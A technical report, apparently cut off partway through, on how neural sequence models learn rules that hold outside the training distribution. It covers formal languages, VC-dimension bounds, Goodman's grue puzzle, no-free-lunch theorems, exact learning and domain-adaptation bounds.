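# Learning rules that hold outside the training distribution: theory and tests for neural sequence models

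## What it means to learn a rule, and what counts as out of distribution

A neural sequence model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, reads a string of symbols and assigns a probability to each symbol that could come next. Training adjusts the model's many weights until it predicts a finite collection of example strings well. The examples follow some rule, and whoever trains the model usually wants it to be right on other strings the rule covers too. A rule here is a function, or a set of constraints, that fixes the correct output for every input in some domain, including inputs absent from training. An input is out of distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different probability distribution than the training examples did. In the strong case, it had no chance of appearing in training.

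The language aⁿbⁿ consists of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Suppose a training set contains such strings with n from 1 to 25. The string with forty a's and forty b's is then unseen, but the rule still covers it. A model that has learned the rule, given forty a's and one b, should write thirty-nine more b's and stop. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) treats this language as the intersection of two constraints, that the counts must match and that every a must precede every b. For a model that writes one symbol at a time, the rule determines which symbols may come next, and there can be more than one. After aaa, either a or b is allowed, but after aaab only b is.

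### Next-token prediction and the architectures

The model predicts tokens, which are single symbols in toy experiments and words or pieces of words in large language models. At each position of a training string, it outputs a probability for every possible next token, including a special marker for the end of the string, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. To produce text, the program picks a token, appends it and feeds the longer string back in. A model trained this way on aⁿbⁿ sees only strings that obey the rule, never a string like baab labelled "wrong". Adding wrong strings would not be a simple fix. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* that there is in general no recipe for choosing a finite set of strings outside a language that would be enough to teach it, so they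 train networks to turn input strings into output strings instead.

Architectures differ mainly in how information from earlier tokens reaches the current prediction. A recurrent network keeps a running summary, a vector called the hidden state, and updates it at each token. *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models* (Wang, 2023) compares recurrent networks including the LSTM (long short-term memory), which adds a second vector, the cell state, and learned gates that control how much information flows from one step to the next. A transformer uses attention instead of a running summary. At each position, attention scores the available positions for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. Mamba, a state-space model, keeps a running state of fixed size, but how it updates that state depends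 on the current token, so it can retain some inputs and let others fade. For aⁿbⁿ, an LSTM can in principle keep a running count of a's minus b's in its cell state, while a transformer can get the same information by averaging over all positions so far, since the counts match when exactly half the symbols are a's.

### Formal languages and the Chomsky hierarchy

*Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* (Fitch and Friederici, 2012) defines the basic terms for non-specialists. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of them, and a language is any set of strings. Researchers like to test with such languages because they know the right answer for every string and can control exactly what goes into the training set.

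The Chomsky hierarchy sorts languages by the memory that an idealised machine needs to recognise them. A finite-state machine has only a fixed number of internal states as memory, and the languages it can recognise are called regular. "An even number of a's" is regular because two states are enough to track it. The language aⁿbⁿ is not regular, because no fixed number of states is enough. A machine with ten states, for example, must end up in the same state after reading two different strings among a, aa, aaa and so on up to eleven a's. If those strings have i and j a's, the machine cannot treat them differently from then on, so if it accepts i a's followed by i b's, it also wrongly accepts j a's followed by i b's. A machine can recognise aⁿbⁿ if it has a stack, a memory that gives back only the most recently added item, which Fitch and Friederici compare to the trays in a cafeteria. The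 machine adds an item for each a, removes one for each b, and accepts if the stack runs empty just as the string ends. The languages that a machine with a stack can recognise are called context-free. A stack is not enough for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, because checking the b's uses it up and leaves nothing to check the c's against. That language is context-sensitive, and recognising it takes a tape whose entries are all accessible. Mészáros and colleagues trained their models on the examples in the table.

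| Level | Memory beyond a finite set of states | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | none | strings that start with b and have an even number of a's; b's followed by an even number of a's |
| Context-free | a stack | aⁿbⁿ; properly nested brackets such as ([]) |
| Context-sensitive | a tape bounded by the length of the input | aⁿbⁿcⁿ; brackets that pair up but may cross, such as ([)] |

The ranking describes idealised machines, and Mészáros and colleagues warn that it may be unrelated to how difficult a language is for a neural network. Any finite set of strings, including the twenty-five training strings above, is regular, because a machine with enough states can memorise it. Testing whether a network has learned a context-free language therefore always requires strings that were not in its training data.

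### The classical guarantee, and where it needs matching distributions

Learning theory has had a good answer since the 1980s for unseen inputs that come from the training distribution. Let D be a probability distribution over inputs, and let f be the rule, here a function that labels each input 1 or 0 (for example, according to whether a string is in the language). The learner chooses from a set of functions H, called the hypothesis class, which contains f. It receives m inputs drawn independently from D, each with its correct label, and returns a consistent hypothesis h, meaning a function in H that labels all m inputs correctly. The error of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a fresh draw from D. Let ε be the largest acceptable error, and δ the largest acceptable probability of drawing a sample on which the guarantee fails.

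One more quantity measures how flexible H is. H shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some function in H gives exactly those answers. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, VCdim(H) or d for short, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, illustrate it with intervals on a line. An interval can take in both, either or neither of two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one, so d = 2. Their theorem is that if

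m ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every consistent hypothesis in H has error at most ε. With d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 that comes to about 83,000 examples. So roughly d/ε examples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. It makes no difference how many possible inputs there are, what D looks like, or which consistent hypothesis the learner happens to pick.

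The proof is short when H is finite. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is above ε. Each training example is drawn from D, so a bad hypothesis has a chance above ε of getting it wrong. The chance that it fits all m examples is therefore below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Since H contains |H| hypotheses, the chance that any bad one fits all the examples is at most |H|·e^(−εm). This bound falls to δ once m reaches (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ), which is about 990 examples for a thousand hypotheses and the same ε and δ as before.

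The proof uses ε both as the rate at which the hypothesis fails on test inputs and as the rate at which training examples reveal the failure. These rates are equal only because both kinds of input come from D. If the test inputs come from another distribution, a hypothesis can fail on all of them even though no training example could have revealed the failure. In the running example, let H contain the function that accepts aⁿbⁿ for every n and, for each N, the function that accepts aⁿbⁿ only up to n = N. This class has VC dimension 1, which is nearly the smallest possible. After training on n from 1 to 25, the function with N = 25 is consistent with the training data and has zero error under the training distribution, but it is wrong on every aⁿbⁿ with n > 25.

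For infinite classes, Blumer and colleagues imagine a second sample of m inputs alongside the first. A bad hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the first sample would probably make at least εm/2 mistakes on the second. Because both samples come from D, every way of shuffling the 2m inputs between them is equally likely, and the chance that all the mistakes land in the second half is at most 2^(−εm/2). A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (2em/d)^d different patterns of answers on 2m inputs (e is the base of natural logarithms). That number grows only polynomially in m, so its product with the exponentially shrinking chance goes to zero as m grows. The argument fails if the second sample comes from a different distribution, because the shuffles are then no longer equally likely.

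Within its own setting the bound leaves little room for improvement. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved that for small ε and δ any learner, even one with unlimited computing power, needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples in the worst case. The remaining logarithm is the price of relying on a single consistent hypothesis. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that if a learner splits the data into three parts, fits a consistent hypothesis to each and takes the majority vote, the error is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m, which matches the best possible rate. (The constant in their theorem is ten million, so this is a result about growth rates and not one for planning an experiment.)

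As Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) point out in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, the standard theorems explain little about how well present-day networks do, even on familiar inputs, because the networks' VC dimension is typically far too large and the number of training examples far too small.

### How test inputs can differ from training inputs

For decades researchers tested language software on a random held-out portion of the same data, which is the case the classical bound covers. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers and 619 experiments, lists many findings of models that score at or near the top on such random splits but fail under other conditions. Most of the shifts that matter for rule learning are covariate shifts, in which the correct output for a given input stays the same and only the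 mix of inputs changes. If p(x, y) = p(y|x)·p(x) is the joint distribution of inputs x and outputs y, covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y|x). Much then depends on whether the test inputs stay inside the support of the training distribution, the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability.

The training and test distributions can cover the same inputs in different proportions. Suppose 95 percent of the training strings have n up to 5 and the rest have n from 6 to 25, and these proportions are reversed in the test. Every test string could have appeared in training. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this sub-population shift, in which the training distribution is a weighted mixture of several domains and the weights change. A standard remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by q(x)/p(x), its probability under the test distribution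 divided by its probability under the training distribution. This does not help with test inputs for which p(x) = 0, because there are no training examples of them to weight.

The remaining shifts go outside the support.

A test string can be out of distribution because it combines familiar parts in a new way. Suppose each string consists of a block aⁿbⁿ followed by a block cᵐdᵐ, with n and m between 1 and 5. The training set includes every block, but never n = 3 together with m = 4, so only the pairing is new in the string aaabbbccccdddd. Hupkes and colleagues classify tests like this as compositional generalisation.

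Some tests use strings of *greater length* than any in training. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) does this for 125 regular languages. For each language, it trains GPT-2 models, a small and fairly old type of transformer, on 10,000 strings of length up to 50 and tests them in length bands of 50 up to length 500. It counts a success only if accuracy stays near its in-distribution level beyond length 100. Shorter strings can also be out of distribution. Wang trained recurrent networks to copy and reverse strings of 6 to 15 letters, and tested them on strings of 1 to 5 letters as well as 16 to 30.

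A test can use symbols that did not appear in training. For example, a model trained on aⁿbⁿ might have to distinguish cccddd, which has the right form, from ccddd, which does not. The rule then has to be "some symbol, then another symbol the same number of times". This is hard partly because a network represents each symbol by its own vector of learned numbers, and the vectors for c and d never received any useful training.

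Some prompts cannot begin any string in the language, such as bbaab, which Mészáros and colleagues use. No continuation can repair the order of the letters, but one more a makes three of each, so the model can still obey the constraint on counts. If it does, they say that it has extrapolated that rule. This case is less clear-cut than the others because the language, as a set of strings, does not determine a correct continuation. A continuation is correct only relative to a particular way of splitting the language into constraints, and Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that the same language may allow several equivalent splits.

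It is often hard to tell whether an input to a large pretrained model falls under any of these headings, because the training set is too large to check easily. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a character-level model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain practically no misspellings, so a misspelt word is reliably new to the model. Toy languages give the same control, but models trained on them are less like the models people use.

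### Low average error and being right on every input

A model can have a low average error on any of these test sets and still be wrong on some inputs. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, distinguish statistical learning, which aims at a low expected error under some distribution, from exact learning, which requires the correct output on every input. They note that exact learning is equivalent to doing well under the worst possible test distribution, because that distribution can put all its probability on a single input where the model fails.

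Identifying a rule exactly can require far more data than reaching a low average error. Suppose the inputs are k-bit strings, all equally likely, and there are two candidate rules, one that always answers 0 and one that answers 1 only on the all-zeros string. Both are linear classifiers, a class whose VC dimension is k + 1, so by the classical bound about k² examples (up to logarithmic factors) are enough to bring the average error below 1/k. But the two rules differ on only one of the 2ᵏ inputs, so no learner can reliably tell them apart until it has seen on the order of 2ᵏ examples. For k = 100, that is roughly ten thousand examples for low average error and more than 10³⁰ to identify the rule. The same gap can occur when a rule's answers are evenly split. If the k bits encode two numbers of k/2 bits each, the rules "left is at least as large as right" and "left is larger than right" both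 answer yes about half the time, but they disagree only when the numbers are equal, which for k = 100 happens about once in 10¹⁵ draws. In general, if p is the smallest probability that two rules in the class disagree on a training input, then with fewer than 1/(2p) examples every learner misidentifies some rule in the class at least a quarter of the time.

These lower bounds assume random examples and a learner that must be able to learn any rule in the class. Relaxing either assumption can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. György and colleagues also prove that for every linear rule on k bits, there is a hand-picked set of at most 2k + 2 examples from which the maximum-margin classifier, a standard method, recovers the rule exactly. A learner that favours the right rule from the start may need very little data.

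The distinction also affects how to read published scores. Delétang and colleagues report the share of correct symbols per string, averaged over test strings, whereas Wang's main measure counts a string as correct only if every symbol is right. A model that gets each symbol right 99 percent of the time, independently, gets a whole 200-symbol string right only about 13 percent of the time. Delétang and colleagues also report the best of ten training runs, which may be considerably better than a typical run, because they wanted to know whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all.

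## Why the training data do not settle the answers on unseen inputs

Training strings with n from 1 to 25 fit the function that accepts aⁿbⁿ only up to n = 25 just as well as they fit the intended rule. A learner that ends up with the intended rule therefore can't owe its choice to the strings alone. The general argument goes as follows:

1. For any finite set of training examples that leaves some inputs out, many functions give the correct output on every example.
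2. Some of these functions give different outputs on the inputs left out.
3. The examples support all of these functions equally.
4. So if a learner picks one of them over the others, something besides the examples explains the choice.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever besides the training data determines its answers on unseen inputs. It can be a deliberate restriction of the hypothesis class or a side effect of the architecture and training procedure.

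*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows by counting that many functions fit the training data but disagree on unseen inputs. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has seen the outputs for m inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs can still have any of the k outputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit. For any one unseen input, these functions split evenly over the possible outputs, with kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ giving each one. In the paper's example, the inputs and outputs are the numbers 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and about 15 quintillion of them map 0 to any given output.

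Equal support follows from Bayes' rule. If h₁ and h₂ both fit the data, they give the observed outputs the same probability, so

P(h₁ | data) / P(h₂ | data) = P(h₁) / P(h₂).

The training data eliminate any function that gets an example wrong, but they do not change how probable the remaining functions, such as h₁ and h₂, are relative to one another.

Restricting the learner to a small hypothesis class does not settle the answers on unseen inputs, even though the classical guarantee is stronger for smaller classes. In the example with 19 numbers, most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. It belongs to the class of linear functions a₁x + a₀, with arithmetic modulo 19, which has 361 members. But f₂(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three observations, and it sends 0 to 9. It belongs to the class of functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which also has 361 members. The bound for finite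 classes is the same for both because it depends only on the number of members. The second class looks rigged, and Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built it from f₂, but they argue that nothing in the formal theory identifies it as rigged.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point with ordinary words in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. The web page *Goodman's original definition of grue* gives his exact wording. The predicate "grue" "applies to all things examined before t just in case they are green", and to all other things just in case they are blue, where t is some fixed time. If every emerald examined before t was green, then every one of them was also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore both fit all of these observations, but an emerald not examined before t will be green if the first sentence is true and blue if the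 second is.

In Goodman's version of grue, no emerald changes colour, and he later wrote that his definition did not require it. If all emeralds are grue in his sense, those examined before time t are green and the rest are blue. In many retellings, emeralds instead turn from green to blue at t. Aaronson and colleagues, for instance, define grue as green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter. Goodman's version is closer to machine learning because t separates examined things from unexamined ones, much as the edge of the support separates inputs that could occur in training from inputs that could not.

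The same construction works with properties other than colour. Goodman also defined "grund", which applies to a thing if it has been examined up to t and is green, or has not been examined by then and is round. The same green emeralds confirm that all emeralds are grund, and hence that the unexamined ones are round. Goodman varied the subject of the sentence as well, defining an "emerose" as an emerald examined before t or a rose examined later. The evidence that all emeroses are green is then also evidence that the roses examined later are green.

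### The red pixel

Aaronson and colleagues state the puzzle in machine-learning terms. Someone trains a network to tell cat photos from dog photos, and in every training photo the top-left pixel is red. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if that pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The intended function is x. Another candidate is x XOR y, which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1.

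| Photo | Top-left pixel | Occurs in training | Answer under x | Answer under x XOR y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | red | yes | cat | cat |
| dog | red | yes | dog | dog |
| cat | yellow | no | cat | dog |
| dog | yellow | no | dog | cat |

More training photos of the same kind would not help distinguish the two functions, since y is 0 in all of them. A network can represent both about equally easily. Yet nobody seriously expects a practical image classifier to start calling cats dogs because of one yellow pixel, so we need to explain why it succeeds. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that the explanation can't come from the training distribution, the test distribution, the sample or the hypothesis class. One can fix all four and still get either outcome, depending on which hypotheses the learning algorithm favours by default.

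### Two replies: simplicity and experience

Goodman argued that whether a predicate seems contrived depends on the vocabulary one starts with. "Grue" seems more contrived than "green" to us because its definition mentions a time. But let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. For people who grow up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" is the contrived predicate, because it applies to things examined before t if they are grue, and to other things if they are bleen. Similarly, one could parameterise a classifier so that x XOR y is simple to write down and x is complicated.

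Ebtekar and colleagues make this point in general terms. Suppose a learner assigns an initial probability ν(h) to each hypothesis h. A standard result in coding theory gives a binary code that describes each h in about log₂(1/ν(h)) bits. If the learner gives f₂ a probability of one half, that code describes f₂ in one bit. So for any preference among hypotheses, there is a language in which the preferred ones have the shortest descriptions, and "choose the simplest" does not determine which hypothesis to choose until someone fixes the language.

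Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that a theorem in classical theory connects the simplicity of a whole class of models to a small gap between training error and error on fresh data. No such theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation, and they argue that using the word "simplicity" for both hides a substantive assumption. A preference for simple rules may still be a good idea. Aaronson and colleagues favour rules that depend on few input features, which excludes both grue and the pixel. But this preference is an assumption one brings to the data, as is the choice of features.

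Another reply is that experience favors "green" over "grue", since people have projected "green" from old cases to new ones countless times and have hardly ever done so with "grue". Goodman's own solution was similar. But experience with earlier problems doesn't determine the correct function for the next problem, just as training data don't determine the outputs on unseen inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying their counting argument again, treating each whole function as a single output. Even if a learner knows the complete correct function for each of many earlier problems, the possible sequences of problems that fit this history are split evenly over all functions for the next one.

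They extend this to evolution with a toy population. Each creature has a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, and it survives a day only if its function sends that day's number to itself. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor's function sends those three numbers to themselves. Survivors do better than chance on a new number only if the original population was already biased toward functions that get that number right as well. If the population starts with equal numbers of every possible function, one in nineteen of these survivors gets through a fourth day with a new number. Natural selection can strengthen an initial bias but can't create one. Experience can still teach a lot to anything that starts with a decent bias, which presumably includes people.

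### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, turn the argument into a statement about average performance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a simple example. On each of three mornings, a learner predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. There are 8 possible histories. There are 128 possible methods, since a method makes one of two predictions for each of seven possible records (one empty, two of one day and four of two days). Every method makes no mistakes in exactly one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one.

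For any prediction method, a pattern of hits and misses over the three mornings, such as hit, miss, hit, determines whether there was oatmeal each morning. The method's first prediction was a hit, so it matches what happened on the first morning. That outcome determines the second prediction, which was a miss, so the opposite happened on the second morning. The third morning's outcome follows in the same way. Each of the 8 patterns therefore corresponds to exactly one history. If all histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average.

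The general theorem for two labels has the same form. If we average over all possible labellings of the inputs, weighted equally, and count only mistakes on inputs outside the training set, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies this result to cross-validation, which compares several algorithms on held-out data and keeps the best one, and anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst. Over all target functions, weighted by the size of the win, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it.

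Giving all labellings equal weight amounts to assuming that a separate fair coin decides the label of every unseen input. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so all algorithms do equally badly there. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take this criticism from earlier work and add that Wolpert must justify the equal weights. Wolpert replies, in effect, that he uses them as a tool and does not claim that the world is like that. He also argues that unequal weights by themselves don't justify any particular algorithm, because its performance depends on how well it matches the actual weights.

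That second point seems right, and it limits a common answer to the theorems. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), for example, attributes the success of transformers across text, images and physical data to the fact that natural data are structured and compressible, so the networks' biases fit them. This is plausible but incomplete. The data must have the right kind of structure, because a world in which all emeralds are grue is also highly structured and has a short description.

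A weaker result holds without averaging. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a problem on which it fails and another such algorithm succeeds. In a textbook version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, the learner sees examples of at most half of the possible inputs. Its expected error is then at least a quarter for some labelling, while a learner that always outputs that labelling makes no mistakes.

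This does not contradict the classical guarantee, which is relative to a hypothesis class known to contain the rule. If the class contains every function on N inputs, its VC dimension is N, and the bound requires more examples than there are inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore think of standard methods as taking both data and a class of models as input, and as justified relative to that class. This seems a good answer for familiar inputs, but it doesn't carry over to the yellow pixel, where both candidate rules can be in the class and no input from the training distribution distinguishes them.

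### Conditional probabilities outside the support

Concept shift changes p(y|x), the distribution of outputs for a given input, whereas covariate shift does not. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this distinction is not well defined when test inputs lie outside the training support. The conditional probability p(y|x) is p(x, y) divided by p(x). For an input that could not occur in training, both are zero, so one can assign p(y|x) any value there without changing the training distribution.

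In the pixel example, let f_S be the labelling function of the training distribution and f_T that of the test distribution. Concept shift is usually measured as the average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| over test inputs. If every test photo has a yellow pixel, completing f_S with the intended answers gives a concept shift of 0, and completing it with the XOR answers gives 1. Both completions fit the training data equally well. Earlier theorems bound the test error by the sum of the training error, a term for the change in inputs, and a term for concept shift. Under support mismatch, the concept-shift term can be arbitrary and cannot be estimated by any amount of sampling.

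Whoever wrote the rule knows that the correct output for aⁿbⁿ "stays the same" at n = 40, but a learner that sees only strings can't get this information from the training distribution. The training distribution also doesn't determine how a language model should continue a prompt that no training string begins with, such as bbaab.

Chen and Xia pair test inputs with nearby training inputs and compare the labels within each pair, so the comparison is always well defined because it uses each labelling function only where that function has data. They choose the pairs by optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another over the least total distance. Their error bound requires the learned function to change slowly as the input changes. This is reasonable for many measurements but not for exact rules on strings, since changing a single letter can flip membership in aⁿbⁿ. If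 the training strings have at most 50 letters and the test strings have 80, each test string is at least 30 edits from any training string. For a 0-or-1 function that can flip with one edit, the bound on the error is then at least 30, which is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1.

### Extrapolation uncertainty

One can also measure how much the training data leave open. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, do so for a class 𝒫 of language models. Let S be the set of prompts in the training support, and let d(x′, S) be the distance from a prompt x′ to the nearest prompt in S. The extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ is

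U(δ) = sup TV( P(·|x′), Q(·|x′) ),

where the supremum runs over all prompts x′ with d(x′, S) ≤ δ and over all pairs of models P and Q in 𝒫 that make identical predictions everywhere on S. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of next tokens. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no token in common. If the true rule is itself in 𝒫, then U(δ) is the worst that a perfectly trained model can do within distance δ of the support.

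Suppose again that the training strings are aⁿbⁿ with n up to 25, and that we measure distance in single-letter edits. Let 𝒫 contain one model that always writes as many b's as there were a's, and another that does the same but never writes more than 25. They agree on every training prompt. A prompt of 26 a's followed by 25 b's is one deletion away from a training string. Given this prompt, the first model assigns probability 1 to b as the next token, and the second assigns probability 1 to the end of the string. So U(0) = 0 and U(1) = 1, the largest possible value.

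A class of smoother models constrains predictions on unseen inputs better. Suppose a single edit to the prompt can shift any model's prediction by at most 0.1 in total variation. Two models that agree on S can then differ by at most 0.2 on prompts one edit from S and 0.4 on prompts two edits away. But this class excludes the rule for aⁿbⁿ, because adding one b to the prompt can change the correct prediction from "certainly b" to "certainly the end".

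Cen and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by randomly perturbing each prompt, in both training and use, before the model predicts the next token. For example, they insert synonyms. Suppose that for every unfamiliar prompt there is a familiar one with the same distribution of perturbed versions. Then all perfectly trained models in the class must make the same prediction for the unfamiliar prompt, and U is zero at every distance. In their tests on synthetic and real text, the method improved predictions outside the support.

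However, models can agree and still be wrong. If a perturbation cut every run of letters down to 25, all perfectly trained models would treat 26 a's and 25 b's as a finished string. U would be zero for this prompt, and every model would be wrong. The method suits ordinary prose better than counting, because swapping a word in prose for a synonym rarely changes what should come next.

### The case for exact learning

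György and colleagues argue that a low average error on inputs like those in training is the wrong target for learning rules, even though the training data leave so much open. The developer of a general-purpose system doesn't know what users will type, so there is no known distribution over which to average. In deductive tasks, unlike in most of machine learning, every well-formed question has a definite correct answer, and one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. They regard the usual cycle of finding a failure on a new benchmark, adding data and retraining as a sign of optimising for the wrong target.

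They also prove a lower bound on the number of examples a learner needs when it has no built-in bias between the rules "left is at least as large as right" and "left is larger than right", for two numbers that together take up k bits. A transformer that starts from random weights treats the symbols 0 and 1 alike, and likewise the labels yes and no. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout every input turns "left is at least as large as right" into "right is at least as large as left", and swapping yes and no as well turns that into "left is larger than right". A learner unaffected by these swaps has no built-in bias toward either rule, so only examples with equal numbers can separate them. For k = 100 and uniformly random inputs, it needs at least 2⁴⁹ examples, about 560 trillion, to bring its chance of failing to learn the correct rule below a quarter. Pretraining may weaken this obstacle, since a model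 trained on a lot of text no longer treats 0 and 1 alike.

A learner that starts with the exact solution may still lose it. György and colleagues cite a demonstration by Guy Van den Broeck in which a transformer's initial weights solved a logical reasoning problem exactly, but training on instances of the same problem by ordinary next-token prediction could destroy the solution.

Exact learning may be unnecessary if a model errs only on inputs that almost never occur, but judging this requires knowing which inputs occur in use. Uniform draws almost never produce two equal 50-bit numbers, but people often compare equal numbers, so a model that looked nearly perfect under the uniform distribution could fail regularly in use. The case against requiring exact learning is stronger for systems with a narrow, stable job, and György and colleagues grant that systems do not strictly need to succeed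 in every novel situation to be useful in practice.

They also concede that exactness makes no sense for tasks like image recognition, where only the data define the right answer, and that questions in natural language are rarely fully specific. They support their case with failures of language models on simple puzzles and planning tasks, but acknowledge that newer models often fix the reported problems. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on those failures, which come from models of 2025 and earlier and are weak evidence about current systems.

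No finite test can establish that a model is right on infinitely many inputs, so a developer who aims for this needs proofs about the model, or at least an active search for counterexamples. György and colleagues recommend work on both.

A stricter goal does not by itself help the learner reach it, because the same functions still fit the same examples. György and colleagues therefore also propose building known symmetries of the task into the model or choosing the examples deliberately. In Dana Angluin's original formulation of exact learning, from the 1980s, the learner can ask a teacher questions, including what the correct label for a particular input is. Such a learner could ask about one cat photo with a yellow top-left pixel, and the answer would rule out either x or x XOR y.

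## Guarantees when training and test inputs overlap

The classical guarantee requires training and test inputs to come from the same distribution. A weaker requirement is that the two distributions are similar in the respects that matter. Research on *domain adaptation* was an early attempt to make this weaker requirement precise. In domain adaptation, a learner has many labelled examples from one source, such as emails that existing users have marked as spam or not, and must do well on another, such as a new user's inbox.

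### The discrepancy bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, compare the two distributions only on events of the form "h and h′ disagree", where h and h′ are functions in the hypothesis class H. The discrepancy is the largest change in the probability of such an event:

disc = sup | Pr_train[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_test[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] |,

where the supremum runs over all pairs in H. (The paper uses twice this number.) Let λ be the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single function in H achieves. Then every h in H satisfies

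test error of h ≤ training error of h + disc + λ.

To see why, let h\* be a function that achieves λ. On test inputs, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most disc higher on test inputs than on training inputs. On training inputs, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the probability of disagreement there is at most the sum of their training errors. Adding these terms gives the bound, since the training and test errors of h\* sum to λ.

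If H has finite VC dimension, unlabelled samples from both sources are enough to estimate the discrepancy. Total variation distance would also give a valid bound, but no finite sample is enough to estimate it for arbitrary distributions. Estimating λ requires test labels, but λ = 0 if the intended rule is in H, as this report usually assumes.

The discrepancy can be as large as possible even when the inputs have barely changed. Take the photos with the red pixel, and suppose H contains both x and x XOR y. These functions disagree exactly when the pixel is yellow. No training photo has a yellow pixel, so if every test photo has one, disc = 1. The bound then allows a test error of 100 percent for every function in H, including x, which makes no mistakes. Aaronson and colleagues think the discrepancy is almost never small in the cases people care about. The supremum includes every pair of functions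 in H, however unlikely the learner is to choose either of them.

### What no learner can do without further assumptions

The bound above shows that small discrepancy and small λ are enough together. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove that covariate shift, the assumption that the correct output for each input stays the same, can't replace either condition for any learner that sees labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs.

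In an example with small discrepancy, 2,000 evenly spaced points lie on a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the test inputs are the even-numbered points. H consists of thresholds, functions that output 1 below some cut and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and the numbers of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most one, so the discrepancy is at most 1/1000. Covariate shift holds whatever the test labels are, because no point is in both sets. The learner receives the same data whether the test labels are all 0 or all 1, and its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case its error rate is at least 1/2.

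A similar construction keeps λ small but allows a large discrepancy. Training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and label 1 elsewhere. All test inputs lie between 0.99 and 1, at points absent from training. If the test labels are all 1, the function that always outputs 1 is wrong on 2 percent of training inputs and no test inputs. If the test labels are all 0, the threshold function that outputs 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it is wrong on 1 percent of training inputs and no test inputs. So λ is at most 0.02 in either case, and again the learner can't tell which case it is in.

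Reweighting the training examples to match the test inputs can also fail in this example. It puts the weight on the examples beyond 0.99, so the reweighted learner answers 1 on the whole test region. An ordinary learner picks the threshold at 0.97 and answers 0 there. One of them is always right and the other always wrong, but the learner can't determine which from the data. The less contrived yellow pixel example has the same structure, since λ is 0, the correct answer for each photo stays the same, and the discrepancy is 1.

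### The weight ratio

Another approach is to ask how much rarer an event can be in training than at test. Aaronson and colleagues use a quantity from earlier work on domain adaptation, the weight ratio:

ρ(ε) = inf Pr_train[E] / Pr_test[E],

where the infimum runs over all events E whose test probability is at least ε. It lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 if the distributions are the same.

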